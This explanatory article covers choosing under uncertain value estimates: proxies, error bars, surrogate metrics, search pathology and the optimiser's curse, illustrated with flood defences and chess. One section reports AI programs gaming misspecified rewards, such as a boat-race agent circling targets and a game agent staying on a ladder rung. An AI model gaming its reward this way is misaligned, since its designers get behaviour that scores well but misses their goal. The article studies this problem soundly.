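# Acting on uncertain value estimates: proxies, error bars and the optimiser's curse

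## Value estimates, error bars and outcomes that no model covers

Decision analysis is the practice of choosing between options by estimating how good the result of each would be and comparing the estimates. This requires a model of how each option leads to outcomes, how probable those outcomes are and what they are worth. For some outcomes no model can supply all of this, and the chooser has to use a stand-in number with some statement of how wrong it may be. Statisticians, philosophers and researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have all studied how to choose sensibly in that position. A city council comparing two proposals faces the same kind of difficulty as a program that scores thousands of candidate plans.

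### The basic terms

Suppose a coastal city must protect a low-lying district from flooding. It can raise its levee or plant a belt of mangroves to break the waves before they reach land. Engineers have long experience with levees and international standards for building them, but mangrove belts have less of a track record. EcoShape's *Working with uncertainties* (2021), a white paper from a Dutch consortium that promotes nature-based flood defences, acknowledges that doubts about performance often deter planners from using such defences.

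An option is anything the city could decide to do, including leaving the coast as it is. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler defined an option's true value as the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power (reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). An expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Smith and Winkler imagine a consulting study that costs $50,000, where calculating the true value might cost millions. True value in this sense is different from what eventually happens. A levee with an excellent true value can still meet a freak storm in its first winter, and since the city lives through only one sequence of winters, it never observes the average, even afterwards.

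The affordable study produces a value estimate. Suppose it puts the net benefit of the levee at 40 million euros and that of the mangroves at 45 million. Nobody can measure fifty years of avoided damage in advance, so the consultants measured how much a trial strip of mangroves lowers the waves behind it and converted wave height into money. Wave height is a proxy here, a quantity that stands in for a true value that nobody can compute or observe. A good result on the proxy does not guarantee a high true value, because a mangrove belt that flattens waves very well might still let a slow, high surge through.

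An error bar shows how far an estimate may lie from the true value. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the international committee that sets rules for reporting measurements, describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement, and it includes "measurements" that are really computations. An error bar is usually one standard deviation. Suppose the error bar is 5 million for the levee and 20 million for the mangroves. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68 per cent of true values fall within one error bar of their estimates, which means 35 to 45 million for the levee and 25 to 65 million for the mangroves. Metrologists call such a range a coverage interval. In the glossary of IAS (2022), a body that accredits laboratories, the interval's stated probability is "based on the information available".

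An estimating method is biased if its errors don't cancel out over many repetitions, as when consultants habitually forget maintenance costs. This is a different fault from a wide error bar, since an unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong on any one occasion. Smith and Winkler call estimates conditionally unbiased if they average out to the true values, whatever those values are. In symbols, E[V<sub>i</sub> | μ<sub>1</sub>, …, μ<sub>n</sub>] = μ<sub>i</sub>, where V<sub>i</sub> is the estimate for option i and μ<sub>i</sub> is its true value.

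Before the consultants reported, the city's engineers had some idea of what coastal schemes tend to be worth, perhaps 10 to 50 million euros for most of them. That earlier distribution of plausible values is the prior. An optimiser is any procedure that searches a set of options and picks one with a high estimated value. A council that reads two numbers and takes the larger is an optimiser, and so is a program that scores ten thousand planting layouts and keeps the best. On the estimates alone, the mangroves are worth 5 million euros more.

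### Four reasons why a model gives no answer

Sometimes the chooser already knows enough to work out the answer, but the calculation is too long to carry out. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Dearnaley's essay on AI systems that learn what people want, gives chemistry as an example. In principle chemistry follows from quantum physics, but nobody has a quantum computer large enough to derive it, so chemists use coarser models, each good only over a limited range. The city's modellers have the same problem if they would need to simulate how every wave hits every stem. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, and more computing power would remove it without any new observations.

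In other cases the chooser has plenty of computing power but no data near the outcome. Flood records describe past storms, and EcoShape points out that climate change pushes conditions beyond recorded experience. More of the usual data may not help at all, as Young (2026) proves with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Someone flips a fair coin and hides it. At place A, every observation is a fresh coin flip, unrelated to the hidden one. At place B, an observation shows the hidden coin. If the question concerns B, even a million observations at A don't reduce the uncertainty, though a single observation at B would remove it.

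Young also considers the less extreme case in which a small share η of the observations comes from B, with some noise. The number of observations needed then grows in proportion to 1/η, and n observations are almost no help unless η is at least about 1/n. In the mangrove example, if the surge that worries the city comes once in two hundred winters and ordinary winters carry no information about it, twenty winters of careful measurement barely reduce the uncertainty.

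Someone who lacks data at least knows which question is open, but someone whose model omits the right hypothesis may not. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They give the example of a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting it by hand. Her model includes only two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it does not. She can consistently give the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1 without ever considering that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The example is based on an Australian case from the 1920s in which the moth did destroy the cactus, though some other pest controls imported to Australia had worse results. The omitted possibility can also be a benefit. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's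 first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Its planners chose it over imported coal without considering the climate, which today looks like one of the best reasons for their choice.

The last reason is that the people concerned may have no settled view of what a coast is worth, so the city might know precisely what coast each option will produce and still be unable to put a number on its value. EcoShape calls one form of this "ambiguity", or "knowing differently". Some people want a cheap structure with a single function, others want a costlier one with side benefits, and they disagree about whether protection is a collective or an individual responsibility. These differences may be irreducible, and the views equally legitimate. Dearnaley adds that a model of human preferences, like a model of physics, has a limited range, so an AI system could forecast an unfamiliar outcome correctly and still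 misjudge whether people would welcome it.

The definition of true value is hard to apply in this case, because even an unlimited analysis can find an expected value only if there is a scale of value on which to take the average. Where residents have never formed a view, there may be no single correct number to estimate. An error bar would then describe the spread of defensible valuations rather than how far the estimate might be from a true value.

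### Chance, and doubt about the model

The technical literature calls uncertainty due to chance "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, and all other uncertainty "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge. Someone who knows that a die is fair cannot predict the next roll but has no doubt about the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, generalises this: anyone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes would have no epistemic uncertainty, even with several outcomes still possible. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A coin toss counts as chance in most models, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that it becomes a matter of ignorance in a model that tracks the coin's physical state.

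Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner split between two directly opposed models. This learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between models, but very low if it means the number of models the learner still considers possible. Plainer terms are safer, such as "chance" for variation within a trusted model and "doubt about the model" for what *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) lists as ignorance of the model itself, its parameters or the range over which it holds.

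A single expected value does not separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about outcomes under a given model. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains, in a discussion of physics, that one kind of probability, a rational degree of belief, can express both. The chooser multiplies the probability of each model by the probability of each outcome under that model and by the value of the outcome, then adds the results into one number that does not show where each probability came from.

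Two bets illustrate the loss. Each pays 60 euros when a die shows six. The first die is fair. The second comes from a factory where one die in six has a six on every face and the others have no sixes. Both bets are worth 10 euros on average, so for a single roll, a chooser who cares only about averages has no reason to prefer either. Over a hundred rolls, the fair die pays about 1,000 euros, give or take about 220, while the factory die pays either 6,000 or nothing. One roll is also enough to tell which kind of factory die it is, whereas rolling the fair die reveals nothing new about it. In the city's case, luck with the weather tends to even out over the decades, but a mistake about how mangroves behave in a surge applies to every kilometre of the belt in every storm.

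The factory example is easier than many real decisions because the probability, one in six, is given. Steele and Stefánsson remark that the gambles people face in life seldom resemble dice or roulette, where the probabilities are objective and easy to work out. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Decision theorists have since proposed rules for choosing without probabilities. If the city has no defensible probability that its mangrove model is sound, the 45 million rests partly on a guess.

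### When the error bar is itself wrong

Calibration is agreement between stated uncertainty and actual errors. Suppose the consultants made a hundred past estimates, each with an error bar of one standard deviation, and the true values later became known. If about 68 fell within their error bars, the consultants are well calibrated; if only 40 did, their error bars are too narrow. This test needs true values, and Smith and Winkler observe that the true value of a recommended option typically never comes to light. The untried option, whose error bar most needs checking, therefore has the least record to check it against. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning. Young cites a stronger result by Foster from 1998, that a forecaster can achieve calibration even when an adversary picks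 the sequence of outcomes.

A model is misspecified when the true state of affairs is not among the possibilities it represents. The conservationist's model is misspecified if the moth turns out to eat native plants. More data may not help, because updating only shifts probability among the hypotheses already in the model. Suppose a model allows only two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time or 60 per cent, and starts with even odds between them. The coin is in fact fair. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the odds are almost 800 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent. Almost no stated doubt remains, yet the conclusion is false. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the corresponding point about decisions: an action can be optimal by the chooser's own beliefs and still turn out badly, because optimality in this sense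 does not depend on whether those beliefs match reality. JCGM's advice to include every source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty is sound, but analysts can apply it only to the sources they can think of.

### The decision that remains

The city still has to choose. In the conservationist's table, the status quo looks like the one certain option because carrying on as before leads to the same thriving cactus in both states. On a coast, the status quo is seldom that certain. EcoShape separates uncertainty about the problem, such as how fast the sea will rise, from uncertainty about a particular solution. Uncertainty about the problem remains whichever solution the city picks, and even if it picks none. Doing nothing therefore needs a value estimate and an error bar like any other option, even if few people want it. The Ecologist's *Coastlines 'need natural defences'* reports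 a survey in which over 85 per cent of respondents opposed leaving coasts unprotected. The levee is also a less safe benchmark than it looks. Engineers may design such a structure to last twenty years, but it often stands for much longer, under conditions they never considered.

When the council compares options, an overestimate does harm if it lifts an option to the top of the list, but not if the council rejects the option anyway. With an error bar of 20 million on the mangroves, a lead of 5 million could easily come from error alone. If the council asks for two hundred designs instead of two, the design with the highest estimate will tend to be one that the consultants happened to overrate, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Error bars that are well calibrated across all two hundred designs can then be wrong for the one that the city builds.

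## Making an estimate where the model stops

The consultants' estimate of 45 million euros for the mangroves covers construction costs and avoided flood damage. A mangrove belt also shelters young fish, but the consultants had no model of the local fishery and left the fish out. The total therefore includes exactly zero for the fish, a value no one believes. Because an omitted item has no error bar, the council sees no sign that this zero is uncertain. The principle of the best available proxy is to replace such a zero with the best estimate available, however rough, and to state honestly how wrong it may be.

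### When a rough estimate beats a blank

Suppose that similar fish nurseries elsewhere are worth 50,000 euros a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. If the city enters zero for its own nursery, the typical error is about 54,000 (in thousands, the square root of 50² + 20²). A quick local study with an error bar of 40,000 would be more accurate than zero, while a very poor one with an error bar of 80,000 would be less accurate. Even if the city knows nothing about this particular nursery, it can do better than zero by entering the average of 50,000 with its error bar of 20,000.

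Omissions do more harm when someone searches for the highest total. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy counts only some of the features that matter, and all features compete for the same resources. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on it could raise a counted one instead. In Neth's example, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources allow any combination with 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. The best combination has 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises only happiness gets 4.25 of it and no beauty.

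A small extension of the example shows the value of a rough estimate. A chooser who gives beauty half its proper weight reaches a total of 6.47, almost the best possible. Any weight between one nineteenth and nineteen times the proper one does better than leaving beauty out. Neth also points out that a one-sided proxy need not do harm. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, a chooser who counts only happiness still raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

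Some omissions don't matter. If both flood schemes helped the fish equally, the benefit would cancel out of the comparison. At 50,000 a year, the nursery adds 2.5 million over fifty years (ignoring interest) to an option that is already ahead, so it cannot change the ranking. A rough estimate can be worse than a blank. If a fishing association supplies the figure with a suspiciously narrow error bar, the council may trust it, when it might have asked about a blank. Searching thousands of planting layouts also exposes the fish estimate to the optimiser's curse.

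### The value of the state at the horizon

Many models stop at a point in time. If the city's calculation ends after fifty years, a worn-out levee and a mature mangrove belt both count for nothing from then on. The usual repair is to add an estimate of what the final state is worth:

value estimate = r(s<sub>0</sub>) + r(s<sub>1</sub>) + … + r(s<sub>T−1</sub>) + V(s<sub>T</sub>)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at step t, r is the benefit that the model predicts in that state, T is the horizon, and V(s<sub>T</sub>) is the terminal value estimate, a single number for everything that comes later. The same sum appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. Van Roy (2025), in the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, illustrates it with a robot on a grid that earns one point for reaching the top right corner and nothing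 anywhere else. Two short walks that stop before the corner both earn zero, even if one ends a step away from it and the other went in the wrong direction, so their sums can differ only in the V term.

A later horizon leaves less for V to estimate, but the model has to predict further ahead, and its errors tend to accumulate with every step. The right horizon depends on whether the model or V is less reliable at that distance.

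Van Roy writes the true goal of chess in one line, as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other. But no program can search from the opening to the end of the game, so chess programs have always needed a V to estimate the value of the position where the search stops. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed an evaluation function that adds up the pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It also subtracts a little for weak pawns and adds a tenth of a point for every legal move.

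Evaluation functions have improved greatly since, but they still make mistakes. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) compared the immediate scores of Stockfish 13, a leading chess program, with its scores after searching twenty moves ahead, ten by each player. It used about 100,000 positions from random play and as many from stronger play. The immediate scores of winning and losing positions overlapped, especially in positions from stronger play. The scores also did not follow a normal distribution, so a single error bar for all positions would describe them badly.

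Shannon's formula adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, which rewards positions that leave more options open. Keeping options open makes sense because the person choosing usually knows more later. Suppose one flood scheme allows a single follow-up project and another allows ten, all independent and each estimated at 10 million euros with an error bar of 5 million. If the city will learn the true values before it has to choose, the best of the ten will be worth about 17.7 million on average, against 10 million for the single project. If it will learn nothing more, having ten to choose from is worth no more than having one. Counting options is a crude measure, because ten nearly identical projects are worth little more than one, and having thirty legal moves doesn't help if they all lose.

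Where nobody has an evaluation function, records of similar cases can take its place. Forecasters call such a group of cases a reference class, and the average of 50,000 euros for fish nurseries came from one. If the class has twenty-five nurseries with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, the average is accurate to about 4,000, but the next nursery may still differ from the average by 20,000 or so. The city needs the larger figure as its error bar, and the common mistake is to use the smaller one. Choosing the class also takes judgement, because nurseries in similar bays resemble the city's case more closely than nurseries in general, but there are fewer of them to average.

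### Short-term outcomes in place of long-term ones

Often a decision must be made years before the outcome that matters appears. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as an early stand-in for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes, or surrogates, into one forecast of the late one. The method needs an experiment that records who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards. It also needs a set of older records with both early and late outcomes, but these don't have to show who received the treatment.

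Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates. An experiment shows they raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point is associated with a graduation rate half a percentage point higher, and each extra reading point with a rate one percentage point higher. The forecast effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The weights come from the records, so the school doesn't have to guess how much reading matters compared with maths.

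The forecast is right on average under three assumptions. First, the experiment must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. Second, once the early outcomes are known, the treatment must provide no further information about the late one. This assumption, called surrogacy, would fail if smaller classes also taught children patience, and patience raised graduation rates without affecting test scores. Third, people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same prospects in the experiment as in the older records, an assumption called comparability.

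Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points, with an error bar of 1.2. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover them from the first year and a half of data there and the records of 13,725 people at three other sites. The surrogate index gave 6.1 points, with an error bar of 0.6. Assuming that the early gain would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded over the years.

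This result is impressive, but its error bar of 0.6 covers only sampling error and is calculated as if the assumptions were true. The researchers had the full data, so they could test those assumptions. With six quarters of early outcomes, surrogacy passed and comparability failed. They also calculated how far the effect could range if they dropped one assumption at a time. Without surrogacy, the true effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, from −7.6 to +19.4. In ordinary use the late outcomes are missing, so the assumptions can't be tested from the data.

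Results elsewhere are mixed. *Estimating long term treatment effects* reports that in nine long-running trials in development economics, the surrogate index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Its error bars were about half as wide as those from the actual long-term outcomes. The researchers suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound, though the index could still overestimate the effect in a new trial.

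Companies that test changes to websites and apps face the same problem on a scale of weeks. Many of them forecast a change's long-run effect on a measure from its short-run effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls a short-run effect used in this way an "autosurrogate". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared forecasts of this kind from 14 days of data at Netflix with results measured on day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. However, the forecasts identified 79 per cent by one count, and 65 per cent by another, of the changes that the later data would have led Netflix to launch. Overall agreement can be high because many tests show no clear effect at either date.

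The weights from past records can determine whether a proxy is useful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index soon gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting rule that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

A bad surrogate can produce a confident but wrong estimate without any warning. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work*, used data on 64,000 customers from an email-marketing experiment. The surrogate index was off by about 25 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 7 per cent of the time. A statistical check for this kind of failure detected it in only 11 per cent of runs. Chen recommends waiting for the real outcome in a random part of the sample, measuring the forecast error there, and using it to correct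 the remaining forecasts. This correction reduces precision and can also fail when the outcome is rare. In a sample of 30,000 users from another experiment, few of whom bought anything, the corrected intervals contained the true effect only 85 per cent of the time.

### Combining proxies

A chooser with several proxies can usually get a more accurate estimate by averaging them than by picking one. Suppose the city has two studies of its fish nursery. Trial nets put its value at 60,000 euros a year with an error bar of 10,000, and a survey of fishers puts it at 80,000 with an error bar of 20,000. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the square of each error bar, which gives 0.8 for the nets and 0.2 for the survey. The combined estimate is 64,000. Its error bar, in thousands, is 1/√(1/10² + 1/20²), or about 8.9, which is slightly smaller than the error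 bar of 10 from the nets alone.

The gain depends on the errors being independent. If both studies took place in the same unusually good fishing year, they probably err in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights become 1 and 0, which means ignoring the survey. A city that kept the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would report an error bar of 8,900 when the real one was about 10,600.

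Adding more proxies of the same kind does not solve this. Suppose each study's error bar of 10,000 consists of a shared error of 8,000 and a separate error of 6,000 (the squares add to 10,000²). The average of a hundred such studies still has an error bar of about 8,000. A second proxy is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to forecast purchases. Clickbait attracts clicks without interesting anyone in the product. More click data would not reveal the problem, but the time visitors spend on the site might.

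### When deeper search makes play worse

A chess program can rely less on its evaluation function by looking further ahead. The standard method, minimax, evaluates the positions at a fixed depth and then works backwards, assuming that the program always picks the move with the highest value and its opponent the one with the lowest. Chess programmers found that deeper search made their programs stronger, so it was a surprise when *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random.

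For example, suppose an evaluation function mistakes a lost position for a won one, or the reverse, one time in ten, and each mistake is independent of the others. If the program directly evaluates a position in which all thirty of its moves lose, it has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking the position for a win. If it instead looks one move ahead and keeps the highest score, that chance rises to 96 per cent, because one mistake among the thirty moves is enough. Choosing the lowest score on the opponent's turn pushes errors in the opposite direction, so whether deeper search helps overall depends on how won and lost positions are distributed through the game.

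In chess, neighbouring positions tend to resemble each other, which limits search pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan review later work in which such similarity was enough to remove the pathology. They also cite a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues that found it strongest in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few distinct scores. That study found pathology in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah, but not widely in real games. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that a realistic model of the evaluation errors is enough to make pathology disappear.

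Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, instead tries out many lines of play and gives each position the average result of the lines that passed through it. To find out whether more search could make this method worse too, Nguyen and Ramanujan constructed games in which every position is either won or lost and a single wrong move can turn a win into a loss. In the harshest version, where every move but the best one loses, they proved that the most common form of the method can get worse with more search even if its evaluations are perfect. If the program explores widely enough, it averages over so many continuations, most of them involving blunders, that good and bad moves get nearly the same score.

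The proof requires the exploration parameter to be at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for a search of N positions. For a hundred positions that is about 330, while a common textbook value is about 1.4. Nguyen and Ramanujan report experiments that suggest a wider range of pathological cases. Unforgiving positions are also common in real play. In 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move gave up the win.

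### Rewarding the means as if they were ends

A terminal value estimate should enter the sum once, at the horizon. If a designer gives it as a reward at every step, the system can collect it repeatedly without making progress. In a 2016 case, designers wanted a program to finish laps in a boat race and gave it points for hitting targets along the way. It learned to circle through the same targets indefinitely. In 1998, a program that earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to its destination learned to ride in circles.

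*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to three states. A waiting state is worth 0, a stepping stone is worth −1, and the goal is worth M, a large number. From the waiting state, the system reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε at each step. It can then stay there or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state.

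If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer knows that the stepping stone leads to the goal and so gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. By the designer's measure, a full round then earns about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. A system that maximises this measure stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

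Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for reward functions that mix the true reward with the long-run value of each state, in proportions 1 − β and β. However small β is, maximising the mixture leads to the worst possible result in this example if M is large enough and ε small enough. The example is so sensitive because the system cannot visit the rewarding state often, but can stay indefinitely in a state that leads there and is unrewarding in itself. The researchers expect the same problem in more complex settings with these features but have not proved it, and acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems.

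Even a careful designer can make this mistake. AI developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but people also consider what it is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues show that if each clip is a single step and the data are unlimited, the method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as the reward. In a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a program trained with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

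One remedy is to reward progress and penalise setbacks. If the bicycle program loses as much reward by moving away from its destination as it gains by moving closer, riding in a full circle gives it no net reward. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to construct such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. For learned rewards, Van Roy describes a method that assumes people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, then estimates the two separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even a slight mixture leaves the system stuck on the stepping stone.

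## How choosing the highest estimate selects errors

Suppose two options are each worth exactly 10, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 12 three times out of four, and the analyst then picks an option estimated at 12. The highest estimate therefore averages 11, but the chosen option is still worth only 10. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proved that it is general. Someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

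### The proof

As before, V is an estimate and μ a true value. Let b be the option that is truly best and k the option with the highest estimate. Then V<sub>k</sub> is at least V<sub>b</sub>, because k has the highest estimate, and μ<sub>b</sub> is at least μ<sub>k</sub>, because no option is worth more than the best one. Taking averages over the possible errors gives

E[V<sub>k</sub>] ≥ E[V<sub>b</sub>] = μ<sub>b</sub> ≥ E[μ<sub>k</sub>]

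The equality holds because the estimate of b is unbiased. So the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the chosen option, and the average difference is the expected disappointment.

The proof needs only the estimate of b to be unbiased, so the result would hold even if the analyst underrated every other option. The errors need not be normally distributed or independent, and the error bars can differ between options. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same argument and adds that the disappointment is zero only if the estimates are certain to pick out the best option.

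The highest of several unbiased estimates can be biased. Each estimate is right on average over all the times an analyst might make it, but the chooser acts on it only when it beats the others, and at those times it tends to be too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a second, independent estimate of the chosen option would be right on average, because it played no part in the choice. But data set aside for the second estimate cannot help to make the choice.

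### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest case, all options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with the same error bar. According to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the expected disappointment is then 0.56 error bars with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty options. The disappointment grows slowly, reaching about 2.75 with two hundred.

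Suppose the coastal city's council asks for two hundred mangrove designs, each truly worth 30 million euros and each estimated with an error bar of 20 million. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 85 million on average.

Choosing the highest estimate also makes the stated error bars misleading. Across all the estimates, 68 per cent lie within one error bar of the true value, but among the chosen estimates the share is about 59 per cent with three options, 18 per cent with ten and less than 1 per cent with thirty. An analyst whose error bars are perfectly calibrated can therefore look badly overconfident to a client who only learns how the chosen options turned out.

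When the options differ in true value, the best one is more likely to have the highest estimate, so the disappointment is smaller. The 2006 paper gave figures for the disappointment with three options, with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and an error bar of 1, but the simulation behind them contained an error. The corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007) fall much more slowly as Δ increases.

| Δ | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Difference | Chance of choosing the best option |
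|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |

The old figures match a different quantity, the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option. But the chooser doesn't always get the best option. At Δ = 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, but the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average. The total disappointment of 0.54 consists of 0.22 from an inflated estimate and 0.32 from sometimes choosing the wrong option. The second part is zero when all the options are equal, because no choice can be wrong, and small when they are far apart in value, because mistakes are rare.

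### Errors that all the options share

In practice, estimates often share some of their error. Smith and Winkler mention a study of several ways to develop an oil field that uses the same estimate of how much oil is there for all of them. If that estimate is too high, every option looks better than it is, but the ranking stays the same.

In the example with estimates of 8 and 12, suppose the two errors are always the same. Both estimates are then 12 half the time and 8 half the time, so the higher estimate averages 10 and the expected disappointment falls from 1 to 0. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always 12, and the expected disappointment rises from 1 to 2.

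For options of equal value whose errors all have the same correlation r, the calculation is short. Each error can be split into a shared part and a separate part:

error<sub>i</sub> = σ(√r · Z + √(1 − r) · Z<sub>i</sub>)

Here σ is the error bar, Z is a standard normal variable common to all the options, and Z<sub>i</sub> is an independent one for option i. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same split to study the largest of many correlated variables. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it cannot affect the choice, and it averages out to zero. Only the separate part contributes to the curse, so the expected disappointment is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves it.

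Shared error still makes the estimates less accurate. If the oil field holds far less than the study assumed, whichever option the company picked will disappoint, but the field is just as likely to hold more.

An error is harmless to the choice only if all the options share it. Suppose the levee is truly worth 40 million euros, with an error bar of 5 million, and each mangrove design is worth 30 million, with an error bar of 20 million. A single mangrove design will look better than the levee about 31 per cent of the time. If all the error in the mangrove estimates comes from one assumption about how the trees behave in a surge, the estimates rise and fall together, so having two hundred designs makes it no more likely that one will look better than the levee. If the errors are independent, at least one of the two hundred almost certainly will. The risk from a long list of options therefore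 depends on where the errors come from as well as on the list's length.

### When the choice itself gets worse

In the city's case, the mangroves have both the lower value and the wider error bar. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a more extreme example with ten options. Five are worth 10 each, with an error bar of 2 on each estimate, and the other five are worth −20 each, with an error bar of 100. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

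On average, the highest estimate among the good options is 10 + 1.16 × 2, or about 12, and the highest among the bad options is −20 + 1.16 × 100, or about 96. Each bad option has roughly a 37 per cent chance of an estimate above 12. The chance that all five stay below 12 is about 0.63<sup>5</sup>, or 10 per cent, so a bad option has the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time.

Someone who ignores the error bars and picks the highest estimate will expect about 99 on average but receive about −17, which is worse than the −5 they would average by picking one of the ten at random. Choosing only among the five options with narrow error bars would give them 10 every time.

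A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a milder case. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label that estimates how many. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels were made by rolling two twenty-sided dice and adding the difference between them to the true number. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of them are higher than 50. Someone who chooses the box labelled 60 gets 15 fewer coins than expected, but the real loss is 5 coins, because the first box held 50.

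When the error bars are equal and the chooser has no other information favouring one option, the highest estimate is still the best choice. Every estimate deserves the same scepticism, so a correction would lower the highest estimate without changing which option wins. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse in this case makes the estimate of the result too optimistic but leaves the decision sound. When the error bars differ, options with the widest ones are the most likely to get extreme estimates, so a chooser who ignores this will favour the options that the analyst knows least about. The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which lowers high estimates more when their error bars are wide and can change the ranking.

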